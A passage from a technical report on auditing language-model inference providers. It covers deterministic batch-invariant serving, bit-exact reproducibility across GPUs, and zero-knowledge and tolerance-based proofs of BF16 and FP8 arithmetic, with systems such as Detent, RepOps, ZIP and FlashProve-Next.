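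Much of this slowdown is avoidable. The deterministic modes use one conservative kernel for each operation, but many faster kernels are also batch-invariant as long as their settings stay the same. Xin and colleagues built Detent, a system that analyses the code that selects kernels and finds the smallest set of values that the provider has to fix. Llama-3.1-70B has six such values and Qwen3-30B-A3B has nine. A tuning program then looks for the fastest permitted values for the expected traffic, and the server uses them for every batch. Detent typically took 8 to 11% longer per token than the standard settings, with no measurable loss of accuracy. If the traffic changes, the old values can become slow. In the worst case, Qwen3-30B-A3B took about four times as long with values tuned for a different workload.

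Other designs leave the kernels unchanged and control their inputs. *CoRun* (2026) pads batches to fixed shapes and reports 15 to 324% higher throughput than batch-invariant inference. LLM-42, by Gond and colleagues, generates tokens with ordinary kernels, then recomputes short runs of them in a fixed shape before the user sees them. If a token differs, the server resumes from the last one that matched. More than half of the requests never needed this correction. Requests that don't need determinism skip the check.

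At least one developer has built batch invariance into its model's software. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes two attention kernels for decoding. The first computes attention for a whole text on one core, and the second adds numbers in the same order, so the server can use either without changing the result. DeepSeek reports near-zero overhead. This and Detent's results suggest that repeatable serving on one kind of chip can be efficient enough for ordinary traffic.

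Random sampling and FP8 can still make inference unrepeatable. SGLang's *Deterministic Inference* page lists random sampling as compatible with its deterministic mode, but Xin and colleagues found that seeded replies changed in all 20 tests in which another request in the batch chose tokens greedily or used top-p, a rule that excludes unlikely tokens. Some FP8 servers use one scale for a whole batch. Like the shared scale in Karim's program, this lets one request affect the rounding of the others. A provider can prevent this by giving each token its own scale or fixing the scales in advance.

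### The same bits on different chips

Batch invariance holds on one type of chip at a time. *EigenAI* (Alves, Stephens and colleagues, 2026) describes a service in which anyone can challenge a reply and have other operators rerun the request. Each request specifies the software package, GPU type, driver version, sampling rule and random seed. The hashes of the results matched in all 10,000 runs on two H100 machines, but never matched between an A100 and an H100. The hashes covered the model's scores as well as its text, and the scores differed by only about 0.0000001, so many of the replies probably contained the same tokens. But comparing hashes can't distinguish a tiny rounding difference from a substituted model.

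Even identical chips can produce different results if one is faulty. During testing, the team traced some mismatches to bad memory, and it now requires operators to turn on error correction.

In *Verde*, Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues (2025) tried to get the same bits from different GPUs. Their library, RepOps, computes many entries of a matrix product in parallel but adds the terms of each entry one after another, in a fixed order. It also has its own versions of functions such as the exponential, because chips and libraries can round these differently. The first version worked only on a single GPU. It was also limited to 32-bit floating point, because Nvidia's chips follow the common arithmetic standard more consistently in that format than in 16 bits.

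On an A100, Llama-3.1-8B took 98% longer with RepOps than with Nvidia's routines. A one-billion-parameter Llama took 58% longer on an A100 and 218% longer on a T4, an older and smaller chip. Both RepOps and Nvidia's routines ran in 32-bit arithmetic. Providers normally serve models in BF16 or FP8, which is faster, so the slowdown relative to a production server would be larger.

Gensyn, the company behind Verde, now offers RepOps as part of a product described in *Reproducible Execution Environment (REE)*. According to Gensyn's *Internals* page, the product can run models of up to 72 billion parameters by placing their layers on several GPUs. Its kernels add in 32 bits with ordinary multiply-and-add instructions. They may change how they divide the output among cores, but never how they divide a sum. They probably can't use tensor cores for these sums, because the order in which tensor cores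 add differs with each generation of chip. That would be a large loss, since Badash and colleagues put the advantage of tensor cores at ten times or more for some calculations. Microsoft's open-source library *RepDL* also relies on fixed orders of operations and correct rounding.

### Checking a reply by running it again

If a server's inference is repeatable, an auditor who holds the weights can check it without a cryptographic proof. The provider supplies the prompt, settings, random seed and reply, and the auditor runs the model again and compares the result. Gensyn's product ties these items together in a receipt. *Introducing REE* (Ortega, Decker and Boneville) distinguishes checking that nobody has altered the receipt from repeating the run, and only repeating the run shows that the model gave that reply.

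Repeating a run can take less time than the original, because the auditor can process the whole text in one pass, as Sable's prover does. This works only if reading a token gives the same bits as generating it, so the attention kernel's output must not depend on how much of the text was in the cache. Xin and colleagues tested this with Detent on three models, using 512 randomly sampled GSM8K answers from each, and every answer matched exactly.

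This closes the fidelity gap for every reply that the auditor checks, without the loss of quality from integer conversion. In the earlier example, the auditor would run the 10,000 prompts on the floating-point model itself and count the harmful replies. It could then rerun a random sample of the replies that real users received. If the provider had secretly used another model for 1% of those replies, a sample of 500 would have about a 99% chance of including at least one of them.

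Verde lets an auditor who has the weights but too little computing power give the same job to two providers. If their results differ, each provider sends hashes of its intermediate values. The auditor uses these to find the first operation on which they disagree and recomputes only that one. The auditor gets the right answer as long as at least one provider is honest. Both providers need the weights, so this suits open models best.

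The auditor may also lack the same GPU as the provider. Badash and colleagues wrote a simulator that reproduces tensor-core arithmetic on a CPU, and it matched the real chips on all 100,000 random 16-by-16 matrix products in tests. But it took about 50 seconds to multiply two 4,096-by-4,096 matrices. Reading a 4,096-token text with Qwen2.5-32B involves about 1,900 times as much multiplication by weights, which would take roughly a day. The simulator also doesn't yet cover attention or a complete model. Checks that tolerate small rounding differences don't require identical hardware, but they leave the provider some freedom to deviate within that tolerance.

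Repeatability is much less useful to an auditor who doesn't have the weights. The auditor can send a prompt twice and check that the replies match, but a provider that had quietly switched to a cheaper model could also pass this test. Repeatability does make the served model a single function, which a proof of floating-point arithmetic could then cover. Alves and colleagues rerun disputed requests inside hardware that keeps the users' prompts secret. A provider might protect its weights in a similar way, though the auditor would then have to trust the hardware.

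### One model on several kinds of chip

Many providers can't limit a popular model to one type of GPU. They may own several generations of Nvidia chips, or rent whatever is available. If they want the model to compute the same function on all of them, they need something like RepOps, and probably have to give up much of the newer chips' speed advantage.

The alternative is a separate function for each type of chip. The provider must record the hardware that produced each reply, and the auditor needs access to every type. An audit that found three harmful replies in 10,000 on an H100 would not establish how many an A100 would produce. The number of functions also grows quickly, because Detent's results match only when the model, software, number of GPUs and tuned values are the same. A provider with three types of chip, two ways of dividing the model among GPUs and two sets of tuned values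 would have 12 functions to audit.

Software updates can also make results harder to repeat. Gensyn warns that some receipts from earlier versions may not reproduce in the current one, even on the same hardware. A provider would therefore have to keep old software for as long as anyone might want to check an old reply. It could reduce the work by reserving one type of chip for the audited model, but then it couldn't move that model's traffic to other hardware when demand rises.

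## Proving floating-point arithmetic bit for bit

If the order of every sum is fixed, a proof could cover the served floating-point model exactly and close the fidelity gap without changing what users receive. But the proof would take a lot of computation, because it has to reproduce every rounding the chip does.

### One multiplication in BF16

BF16, which *ZipServ* (2026) describes as the de facto standard for running language models, has one sign bit, eight exponent bits and seven further binary digits. A number's value is

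(−1)^s · m · 2^(e − 134),

where s is the sign bit, e is the stored exponent and m is an integer from 128 to 255. The seven stored digits give m once the chip adds the leading 1 that the format leaves out. For 1.5, m is 192, and for 1.0078125 it is 129. Both have e = 127.

To multiply the two numbers, the chip multiplies the integers, which gives 192 · 129 = 24,768. The result needs an m between 128 and 255 again, so the chip divides by 128:

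24,768 = 128 · 193 + 64.

The remainder is exactly half of 128, so the true product, 1.51171875, lies midway between two BF16 numbers. The usual rule rounds ties to the even integer, so the chip rounds 193 up to 194. The answer is 194/128, or 1.515625.

In a proof, the prover supplies the quotient q = 193 and the remainder r = 64, and the equation above becomes a constraint. Lookups check that r lies between 0 and 127 and q between 128 and 255. Without the limit on r, the prover could also write 24,768 as 128 · 190 + 448 and claim a smaller result. The limit on q determines the exponent. For 1.5 · 1.5, the integer product is 36,864, and dividing by 128 gives 288, which is above the limit of 255. The prover therefore has to divide by 256 and raise the exponent by one, which gives m = 144 and the correct answer, 2.25.

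The tie still needs a rule, because 193 and 194 are equally close to the true value. If the proof only required the nearest BF16 number, the prover could choose between them. One way to remove the choice is to split off the last binary digit of q, here 193 = 2 · 96 + 1. Calling that digit d, the prover then shows that

r + d + 63 = 128u + t, with 0 ≤ t < 128,

where u is 0 or 1. In the example the left side is 64 + 1 + 63 = 128, so u must be 1 and the result is q + u = 194. If q had been even, the left side would have been 127 and u would have been 0.

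Rounding up can also push m out of range. For example, squaring 1.4140625 means computing 181 · 181 = 32,761, which rounds to 256 · 128. The prover then has to replace 256 with 128 and raise the exponent by one, which gives exactly 2.

Apart from such adjustments, the new exponent is the sum of the old ones minus 127, and must lie between 1 and 254. The format reserves 0 for zero and extremely small numbers, and 255 for infinity and invalid results, so the proof needs separate cases for these. The sign is s₁ + s₂ − 2s₁s₂, which is 1 only if the two signs differ.

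The multiplications inside a matrix product need no rounding. *DTX* (2026), a design for a training chip, points out that the product of two 8-bit integers has at most 16 bits, and a 32-bit floating-point number has room for 24. The chip rounds when it adds the products.

### Why addition costs more

To add two floating-point numbers, a chip must first align them to the same exponent. In BF16, 256 and 1 both have m = 128, but their exponents differ by 8, so the aligned sum is 128 · 2^8 + 128 = 32,896. Dividing by 2^8 to return to 8 bits gives 128 with a remainder of 128. The remainder is half of 2^8, so this is another tie, and since 128 is even, the result stays at 256.

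The factor 2^8 depends on hidden exponents, so the prover has to show which number is larger and look up the right power of two. The gap between exponents can exceed 200, and 2^200 would wrap around many times modulo a 31-bit prime. The proof therefore needs another case for terms that are too small to change the result, except perhaps by breaking a tie.

Subtraction adds a further step. For 1.0078125 − 1, the chip computes 129 − 128 = 1 on the integers and then has to shift the result seven places to the left to get back to 128. The leading digit can be almost anywhere after a subtraction, rather than in one of only two places as after a multiplication.

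Garg, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *Succinct Zero Knowledge for Floating Point Computations*, counted 89 constraints for a 32-bit addition and 35 for a multiplication. Earlier provers translated the arithmetic into logic gates and needed more gates for a multiplication (8,854) than for an addition (2,456). This is because gates have to do long multiplication digit by digit, while a system built on a large prime multiplies two 24-bit integers in a single constraint.

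The low counts come partly from a looser rule. The prover doesn't show that each result c is the correctly rounded one, only that

|c − g| ≤ δ|g|,

where g is the exact sum or product and δ is a small constant. This takes proofs that certain numbers are not negative, and Garg and colleagues found a way to make them without splitting the numbers into bits. Every integer of the form 4z − 3 with z above zero is a sum of three squares, and no negative number is. To show that 5 is positive, the prover writes 4 · 5 − 3 = 17 as 4² + 1² + 0². They estimated that their prover would be 57 times as fast as one that followed the 32-bit standard exactly, and 236 times as fast for 64 bits, with proofs twice as large.

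With δ = 1/256, the normal rounding limit for BF16, both 1.5078125 and 1.515625 would pass as the product in the example. Garg and colleagues argue that the looser rule helps a dishonest prover little, because a prover who picks the hidden numbers could pick ones with the worst possible rounding anyway. This argument is weaker for an audit, because a commitment fixes the weights in advance and the auditor chooses the prompts. The looser rule then leaves the provider some freedom at every operation, when the exact rule would leave it none.

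### ZIP and double precision

*Zero-Knowledge AI Inference with High Precision* (Riasi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applied floating-point proofs to complete neural networks. Its system, ZIP, works in double precision, a 64-bit format with about 16 significant decimal digits. ZIP uses floating-point constraints from earlier work to prove additions and multiplications, and a new method to prove the non-linear functions.

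One of these is GeLU, a smooth function similar to SiLU. ZIP needs 5,830 constraints for a single input, compared with about 6.8 million if GeLU were built from exact double-precision operations. A public table holds polynomials that approximate GeLU, each on its own interval. The server computes GeLU in ordinary double precision and passes that value to the next layer, so the approximation is used only in the proof. The proof evaluates the polynomial for the input's interval and shows that the server's value is close to the result. Further constraints stop the server from combining coefficients of different polynomials. The proof also hides which polynomial it used, because that would reveal roughly how large the hidden input was.

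The tests used small networks. LeNet-5, which has about 60,000 parameters and reads handwritten digits, took 14 to 21 minutes to prove on a 48-core server, depending on the non-linear function. Those proofs used a shortcut that checks random combinations of the linear results within a small tolerance. Without it, they took 40 to 47 minutes. Proving one inference of a small BERT with 11 million parameters, which classified film reviews, took 37 hours, including 34.5 hours for the linear layers. Checking that proof took another 51 minutes. By contrast, DeepProve proves an integer version of GPT-2, which is about eleven times as large as that BERT, at 174 tokens per minute.

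Riasi and colleagues justify the overhead of proving floating-point arithmetic by the accuracy it preserves. The small BERT classified 85.65% of the reviews correctly in double precision and 77.14% after conversion to fixed-point numbers. A network that estimates people's ages from photographs was off by about 6.2 years on average in double precision, and its fixed-point version failed to converge. But these results probably reflect how the team did the conversion more than any limit of integer arithmetic. Solberg's integer model lost only 1.4 points on MMLU with 8 bits in its matrix products.

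ZIP's proof is also much less strict than its double-precision number format. For GeLU, the server's value may differ from the polynomial's by up to 9%. At an input of 1, where GeLU is about 0.841, a dishonest server could use anything from roughly 0.77 to 0.92. The limit is 0.9% for the exponentials in the softmax and 0.09% for two other functions. Riasi and colleagues acknowledge that a server can deviate within these limits. The proof accepts an honest server's double-precision computation, but it also accepts many others, whereas an 8-bit integer proof with exact tables allows no deviation.

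Double precision doesn't match the served model either, since providers run language models in BF16 or FP8. In double precision, 1.5 · 1.0078125 is exactly 1.51171875. A BF16 chip rounds this to 1.515625, which is less accurate but is the value used to compute the user's answer. The provider would have to serve the model in double precision too, which takes four times the memory of BF16, or accept a new fidelity gap between the two formats.

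Riasi and colleagues describe ZIP as an unoptimized prototype. They expect a 100-fold speed-up from spreading the work over many machines and perhaps 600-fold from special hardware. If both speed-ups were fully achieved, proving the small BERT would take about two seconds. Qwen2.5-32B has about 3,000 times as many parameters, so at the same time per parameter, proving it would take nearly two hours for an input as short as a sentence from a film review.

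### The rounding rules of real chips

A proof of BF16 inference would have to match the chip's actual arithmetic, which often differs from the textbook rule. Badash and colleagues found that Hopper's tensor cores normalize a sum only after adding a whole group of products. The cores also cut off surplus digits instead of rounding to the nearest value. Suppose the running total is 1 and the next term is three quarters of a unit in the last place. Rounding to nearest would raise the total by one unit in the last place, but a Hopper chip leaves it at 1.

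Converting the total to BF16 rounds it a second time. *Formally Verified Synthesizable Floating-Point Data Types in ARCH HDL* (2026) points out that rounding twice can miss the nearest BF16 number by one unit in the last place. If a sum is very slightly above 1 + 1/256, the nearest BF16 number is 1.0078125. Rounding to 32 bits first can remove the tiny excess, leaving an exact tie that then rounds down to 1. A proof that rounded only once would expect 1.0078125 and reject the chip's genuine output of 1.

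FP8 arithmetic is less well documented. According to *FP64 Is All You Want, INT8 Is All You Need* (2026), Hopper's FP8 units keep about 13 binary digits after the point while adding products, and Nvidia's manual gives no precision for the matching instructions on the newer B200 and B300. Someone would have to work out each chip's rule before writing it as constraints.

Non-linear functions raise the same problem. GPU programs often compute exponentials and divisions with fast instructions. *Beyond atol and rtol* (2026) notes that these instructions have larger errors than correct rounding would. For a function with a BF16 input, the prover can store the chip's actual outputs in a table of 65,536 rows. A 32-bit input has more than four billion possible values, so the prover would instead need a description of how the instruction works inside the chip.

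### A virtual machine for checking training runs

*Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, June 2026) proposes proving native BF16 and 32-bit arithmetic at the scale of the largest models, so that regulators could check a developer's claims about a training run, such as how much computing power it used. Training includes the same forward pass as inference, so the paper's estimates also apply to serving.

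The design uses a zero-knowledge virtual machine, a simulated processor that can prove it ran a program correctly. Emulating one BF16 multiplication and addition with the machine's ordinary instructions would take about 1,000 cycles. The proposal adds eight built-in circuits for common operations. The most important one checks a BF16 multiplication and a 32-bit addition in about 90 constraints, with 30 to 50 for the multiplication and 40 to 60 for the addition.

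During training, the GPUs hash six sets of intermediate values per layer at every step. An auditor later picks a step at random, and the developer repeats it on its own GPUs. The virtual machine then checks the recomputed values against the earlier hashes and verifies samples of the arithmetic.

Sampling is necessary because a complete check would take too long. One matrix product in Llama 3.1 405B, for 2,048 tokens, would need about 5 · 10^13 constraints. At the proving speed that Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues assume, 1,024 GPUs would take almost 14 hours to prove it. The proof therefore covers 4,605 random entries of the result. If at least 1% of the entries are wrong, the chance of missing them all is about 10^−20. But a single wrong entry among the 33.6 million would go undetected more than 99.98% of the time. Sampling is good enough for claims about computing power, because a developer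 can't fake much of a training run without changing many numbers. It is less suitable for auditing a chatbot's replies, where a few altered activations might change a token.

The team has tested only the parts that run alongside training.

| Quantity | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Slowdown from repeatable arithmetic, 7-billion-parameter Llama on eight H100s | 1.6–8.2% | Measured |
| Slowdown from hashing, present code | 1.6–3.3% | Measured |
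| Slowdown from hashing, optimized code | 0.5–1.5% | Projected |
| Constraints per multiplication and addition | about 90, possibly 50 to 150 | Estimated |
| Total slowdown for Llama 3.1 405B | about 2–10% | Projected |
| Proving one sampled training step of that model | 2.6 · 10^13 constraints, or about 7 hours on 1,024 GPUs | Projected |
| Time until a deployable prototype | about 36 months | Projected |

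The low percentages cover only the slowdown of training, not the additional work of producing the proofs. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues also note that nobody has yet proved the backward pass of a full language model in native floating point. The backward pass is the part of training that calculates how to change the weights, and they call proving it this way the highest-risk step of their plan.

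The proposal's main circuit doesn't yet match the hardware it is meant to check. The circuit adds one product at a time and rounds to the nearest value, which an H100 doesn't do, so it would sometimes reject that chip's correct results. The proposal lists circuits for individual chips as an open problem.

### The cost for a whole language model

No published system appears to prove a whole language model bit for bit in BF16 or FP8. Song's FlashProve-Next comes closest. It keeps the production number formats but checks only random blocks of the computation, and only to within rounding limits.

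The main obstacle is that sumcheck, which makes integer proofs practical, requires exact sums. If a chip rounds 256 + 1 + 1 to 256, sumcheck rejects this honest result because the exact sum is 258. The prover then has to account for the rounding inside every sum. Qwen2.5-32B does about 32 billion multiplications and additions per token, while Sable, which can skip the intermediate values in its sums, commits to only about 20 million values per token.

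Nobody has built such a prover, so its time per token can only be estimated. At 90 constraints per operation and a million constraints per second, the speed Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues assume for one GPU, proving one token of Qwen2.5-32B would take about 33 days, compared with 0.023 seconds for Sable.

A prover designed for this task would be much faster than a general virtual machine. If it matched Sable's speed of about 1.2 billion lookups per second and needed ten lookups for each multiplication and addition, it would take about four and a half minutes per token, still some 12,000 times as long as Sable. The audit of 10,000 exchanges that costs about $640 with Sable would then cost nearly $8 million. Ten is a guess, but even with two lookups the audit would cost more than $1.5 million.

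Methods that need less computation give up exact equality. *Spain*, which DeStefano, Golub and colleagues presented at the OSDI conference in 2026, requires each equation to hold only within a small error. This lets it handle a division or square root with one constraint, while DeStefano and colleagues say the usual number is a multiple of the number of bits. They tested the system on programs including GPT-2. It doesn't hide the weights.

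*Sum-check protocol for approximate computations* (Bitan, DeStefano and colleagues, 2025) extends sumcheck to sums that are only approximately right. The further a false claim is from the truth, relative to the tolerance, the more likely the verifier is to catch it. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues think a method of this kind could let them produce their proofs with 10 to 100 times less computation. The method would first need a commitment scheme that stays secure when values are only approximate, and an error limit tight enough that tampering can't pass as ordinary rounding.

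## Proving that each production operation stayed within its rounding error

An exact proof of floating-point inference has to reproduce every rounding the chip makes. A check that takes less computation accepts any result that rounding alone could have produced. The provider can then keep its usual chips and kernels, and it doesn't have to fix the order of its sums because the check allows for every order. But many slightly different runs would pass, so the proof covers a set of permitted runs instead of a single function. The larger that set is, the less an auditor learns from the proof.

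### How far a sum of products can be off

Most of the arithmetic in a language model is sums of products. Let u be the largest relative error of a single rounding, which is 2^−24 in 32-bit floating point (FP32) and 2^−8 in BF16. When a chip multiplies a₁ by b₁, it gets a₁b₁(1 + δ) for some δ between −u and u. Rounding after each addition multiplies the running total by another such factor. In a sum of n products, each product is rounded once and then goes through at most n − 1 additions, so it is multiplied by at most n of these factors, whatever the order of the additions.

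Yao, Su and colleagues (2026), in *TAO*, a system for settling disputes about a model's output, use a standard result about such factors. The product of n of them differs from 1 by at most

γ = nu/(1 − nu),

provided that nu is below 1. Adding up the largest possible error of every term gives

|computed sum − exact sum| ≤ γ · (|a₁b₁| + |a₂b₂| + … + |aₙbₙ|),

or γ|a|·|b| for short. For 4,096 products in FP32, nu is 2^12 · 2^−24 = 2^−12, so γ is about 0.00024.

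The sum 256 + 1 + 1 in BF16 shows how close real errors can come to this bound. It has two additions and no products, so γ is 0.00787 and the bound is 258 times that, or 2.03. The result is either 256 or exactly 258, depending on the order of addition, so the error is at most 2 and both results pass.

The bound depends on the size of the terms, which can be much larger than their sum. In BF16, 256 + 1 − 256 comes to 0, while the correct answer is 1. The error of 1 is 100% of the correct answer, but the result passes because the bound is about 4. A fixed limit of, say, 1% of the result would wrongly reject this calculation. Song shows that no fixed percentage works for all inputs.

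Worst-case bounds are loose for long sums because roundings up and down partly cancel. If the roundings are independent and average to zero, the typical error grows only with the square root of n. On that assumption, Yao and colleagues replace γ with about 4u√n, a bound that holds with a probability of at least 99.93%. For 4,096 terms the bound is 0.000015, a sixteenth of the worst case.

The value of u depends on the hardware. Hopper's tensor cores cut off extra digits instead of rounding to the nearest value, so a single step can be off by twice as much. In BF16, n × u reaches 1 at 256 terms and the formula no longer gives a bound, so a long sum needs a more precise running total. A rounding contract therefore has to fit the provider's chips and software.

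### Checking each operation from its own inputs

Suppose an operation triples its input of 100, and the chip records 301 where the exact answer is 300. The contract allows an error of 2, so this passes. The next operation multiplies by 5. A checker that starts from the recorded 301 computes 1,505 and has to allow only for the new rounding. If it started from the exact 300 instead, it would compute 1,500 and have to allow an extra 10 for the earlier step. If that allowance tripled at every layer, it would grow by a factor of about 10^30 over 64 layers.

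Even a single layer is too much to check at once. When Song computed guaranteed limits for one layer of Qwen3-0.6B at a time, the median permitted error was 7.2 × 10^87 times the change that the layer makes to its input, so the check would accept anything. Song's system, FlashProve-Next, therefore checks each matrix product and each attention step separately, always from its recorded inputs.

Small errors can still add up from one operation to the next, and the proof sets no limit on the total. Two runs can both pass and still produce different tokens, just as two honest runs of a production server can.

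### What the provider commits to and records

Song designed FlashProve-Next for commercial services that keep their weights, system prompts and hidden reasoning secret. Before the service starts, the provider publishes a commitment to the weights exactly as it deploys them, whether in BF16, FP8 or a 4-bit format. The commitment also covers the number formats, the hidden prompts and templates, the sampling rule with its secret key, the rounding contract, and a cost for each operation. A public cap limits how loose the contract may be. A one-time setup proof shows, among other things, that the committed weights are valid numbers in the stated format.

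Later proofs use the weights only inside a zero-knowledge proof, so the same commitment works for any number of proofs, but FlashProve's commitment expires after a fixed number of batches. When the provider changes a hidden prompt, it keeps the commitment to the weights and renews only a small part of the rest.

While the model answers a request, small additions to the serving program copy the residual stream and the inputs of every matrix product and attention step. This records about seven times as many values as copying only at layer boundaries. Once the reply is complete, the provider commits to all the recorded values in a hash tree. The output of one operation and the input of the next are the same entry in the tree, so the provider can't show one value to one check and a different value to the next.

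The provider has to change some settings, although Song describes production inference as unmodified. It must keep partial sums and final scores in FP32, which lowered the throughput of Qwen3-0.6B by 1.2 to 2.7%. It must also use Song's sampling rule, which lowered throughput by another 3.8 to 7.2%. The first version of the recorder cut throughput by 53 to 85% because the GPU had to wait for each copy. A later version copies in the background, and it cut the throughput of Qwen3-4B by 1.2% with one short request and 13.1% with eight requests of 8,192 tokens.

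### Random checks and the tolerance test

Checking every operation would take too long, so a hash of the provider's commitment picks a random sample of operations to check. The provider has fixed all the recorded values by then and can't adjust them to suit the sample. An operation that takes twice as much computation is twice as likely to be picked. Song samples separately from the work on the prompt, the work on the reply, and the choices of tokens. With a single pool, a 500-token reply to a 10,000-token prompt would get only about 5% of the checks.

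For each sampled operation, the proof recomputes the result in integer arithmetic from the recorded inputs and the committed weights. It also computes the permitted error, which requires |a|·|b|, so the commitment includes the absolute values of the weights as well as the weights.

Suppose the exact value of a sum of 4,096 products is 2.51 and |a|·|b| is 40. Under the general bound, the FP32 sum may be off by up to 40 · 0.000244, or about 0.01. Storing the result in BF16 may add an error of up to 2.51/256, also about 0.01. The recorded value must therefore lie between about 2.49 and 2.53. The only BF16 numbers in that range are 2.5 and 2.515625, and the proof accepts either.

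*Seal, Then Sample* (2026) also commits to a whole run first and then proves randomly chosen parts of it, but for a fixed-point model. According to Song, its largest test proved 5 of 163 blocks of Llama-2-70B in 1,259 seconds, with only three of them chosen at random. Those three draws would include a single wrong inner block about 2% of the time. *Seal, Then Sample* does not claim that proofs with such low coverage authenticate an entire inference. Its fixed-point model picks the same greedy token as the reference model at about 85% of positions, so the fidelity gap remains.

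### Checking the choice of tokens

The recorder doesn't store the model's scores for the next token, so for each position drawn, the proof recomputes them from the last layer's recorded output, together with a limit on their error. It then checks whether scores within those limits could have led to the token in the reply.

With greedy decoding, a token is acceptable if its score could be the highest once rounding error is allowed for. If the two highest scores are 10.00 and 9.99 and each may be off by 0.02, either token is acceptable. If the second score is 9.90, only the first token is acceptable. FlashProve-Next applies the same idea to random sampling. The proof can recompute the random numbers because they come from the provider's committed key and from values fixed for each request.

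Common sampling methods need a random number for every token in the vocabulary, or a sorted list of all the scores, and both are slow to prove. Song divides the vocabulary into buckets of 32 tokens, draws a bucket, and then draws a token from it, with the same odds as ordinary sampling. In a test with 4,096 tokens and scores uncertain by 0.1, the check accepted 2.6 tokens per position on average, while a simpler version would have accepted 676.

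A provider that knows the key could choose among the accepted tokens. If a token has probability p and its bucket has total probability b, Song estimates that the token is acceptable in at most about

(1 + 2δ)p + δb

of cases, where δ is about 0.0025 for FP32 scores at temperature 1. For a common token this is barely more than p. For a token with a probability of 1 in 10,000 in a bucket with a total of 40%, it is 11 in 10,000. The check is therefore loosest, in relative terms, for rare tokens, which matter most in an audit of rare behavior.

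### How much may deviate

Let σ be the share of the computation, weighted by cost, that lies outside its limits. A random draw misses this part with probability 1 − σ, so k draws find at least one fault with probability

1 − (1 − σ)^k.

With σ = 0.5 and k = 105, the chance of missing every fault is 2^−105, or about 1 in 4 × 10^31. Song makes the chance this small because the draw comes from a hash, and a provider could repeat it in private until it missed every fault. After 2^64 attempts, the chance that any of them succeeds is at most 2^−41, or about 1 in 2 trillion. If an outsider supplies the random seed after the provider has committed, the provider can make far fewer attempts, so Song uses 51 draws per pool.

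The guarantee covers only deviations above the threshold. At the default settings, the proven statement remains true even if just under half of the computation, or just under half of the tokens in every reply, deviates. Smaller deviations will often fail a check, but the proof doesn't guarantee this. If one token in a 200-token reply broke the sampling rule, 105 random draws would find it 41% of the time, and 51 draws would find it 23% of the time.

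A provider can lower the threshold at a cost that grows roughly in line with the number of draws.

| Threshold | Draws per pool | Total draws | Proving cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 105 | 315 | 1 |
| 30% | 205 | 615 | 1.95 times |
| 20% | 327 | 981 | 3.1 times |
| 10% | 691 | 2,073 | 6.6 times |

By the same formula, guarding against a single wrong token in 200 would take about 14,500 draws from the pool of tokens. Checking all 200 would take much less computation.

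Song chose the defaults to catch large savings, such as those from using a smaller model or more heavily compressed weights, and says that detecting small changes to the output is not one of the system's goals. Large savings are easy to detect. When Song compressed the weights of Qwen3-0.6B to 4 bits, operations accounting for 68% of the total computation exceeded their limits, typically by factors of several hundred or more. With simulated FP8 weights, the same share exceeded the limits by factors of 55 to 312. A check at layer boundaries would have flagged only 3.3% of the computation for those FP8 weights.

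One kind of shortcut saved 38% of the computation, but under the first accounting rule, only about 0.01% of the computation counted as bad. Song now also counts an operation as bad if it depends on a bad operation up to three steps back. The guarantee still doesn't cover some more elaborate shortcuts, because tracing every dependency to its origin would multiply the computation needed for the proof by roughly the number of layers.

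Attention over long texts leaves more room for skipped computation. On Qwen3-4B, Song estimates that as much as 55% of all computation at 32,768 tokens could be skipped without any operation exceeding its rounding error limit. Recording one more number per attention head and token lowers this to 37%. Both figures are upper bounds, since they assume perfect knowledge of which work matters least.

### Calibration on real hardware

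A tolerance check is useful only if honest runs pass, so Song first tested 392,928 operations from Qwen3-0.6B and a one-billion-parameter Llama. None exceeded its limit. The largest errors came within 1% of the limit, which is normal because rounding to BF16 can use up nearly all of its allowance.

Tests on a newer Nvidia GPU covered five models, including one in FP8 and one in a 4-bit format. They produced no false rejections among 1.85 million blocks from matrix products and expert networks or 1.96 million results of other operations.

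Even with no failures in 1.85 million blocks, the true failure rate could be as high as about 1.6 per million (the 95% upper limit, if blocks fail independently). At that rate, a proof that checks 315 blocks would fail for about one honest reply in 2,000. Song's target is about one in a million, even for prompts written to cause failures. The case for reaching it depends on the mathematics of the bounds and on the assumption that the provider's kernels satisfy their contract.

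The default settings of PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, broke that assumption by allowing Nvidia's routines to keep some partial sums in BF16. On Qwen3-0.6B, this put 2,268 of 3,024 prompt results from two kinds of matrix product outside the FP32 limits, by up to a factor of 31. Turning off one setting fixes the problem, but an honest provider that overlooked it would have its proofs rejected.

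In mixture-of-experts models, the check on the choice of experts is weak when experts' scores tie. When Song swapped one chosen expert for another, the check detected only 11.5% of the swaps on Qwen3-30B-A3B and 38% on gpt-oss-20b. Many of the tokens had exact ties, so either expert was a valid choice.

### What a failed proof gives away

When the weights are secret, a missing proof can reveal something about them. Rounding errors depend on the model's hidden values, so an outsider learns something about those values each time an honest run can't produce a proof because a value left its limits.

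Suppose an outsider has two guesses about a hidden system prompt. Under the first, a certain request fails about once in a million tries, and under the second it never fails. If the first guess is right, a million requests have a 63% chance of producing at least one failure, so whether one occurs is evidence about which guess is right. Song shows that any failure rate above zero allows this kind of test, given enough requests. Announcing an outage whenever a proof fails doesn't prevent the test, because the outage reveals the failure.

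FlashProve-Next therefore needs a numerical failure rate of exactly zero. Its worst-case bounds provide this as long as the kernels follow the contract. If they don't, Song no longer claims strict zero knowledge, and the provider must withdraw or correct the configuration.

Integer models could have a similar leak. Solberg's function has no output when certain values leave their range, and an outsider would learn something about the weights from the missing output. This is harmless for the open models that Sable is meant for, but a version with hidden weights would have to deal with it.

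### The cost of a proof

Even with random checks, FlashProve-Next is slow. Proving one reply from Qwen3-0.6B with 51 draws per pool takes 450 seconds of GPU time, and preparing the data takes another two minutes. The whole process takes about 103 times as long as generating the reply. The proof is 8 MiB, and a CPU checks it in about 11 seconds. An earlier version, using 105 draws per pool and a smaller GPU, took 3,878 seconds and produced a 150 MB proof.

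The setup for this model, also on the smaller GPU, takes 94 seconds for the commitment and about an hour for the proof. The provider repeats the setup only when the weights or the hidden configuration change. The setup proof is 353 MB and takes a minute to check.

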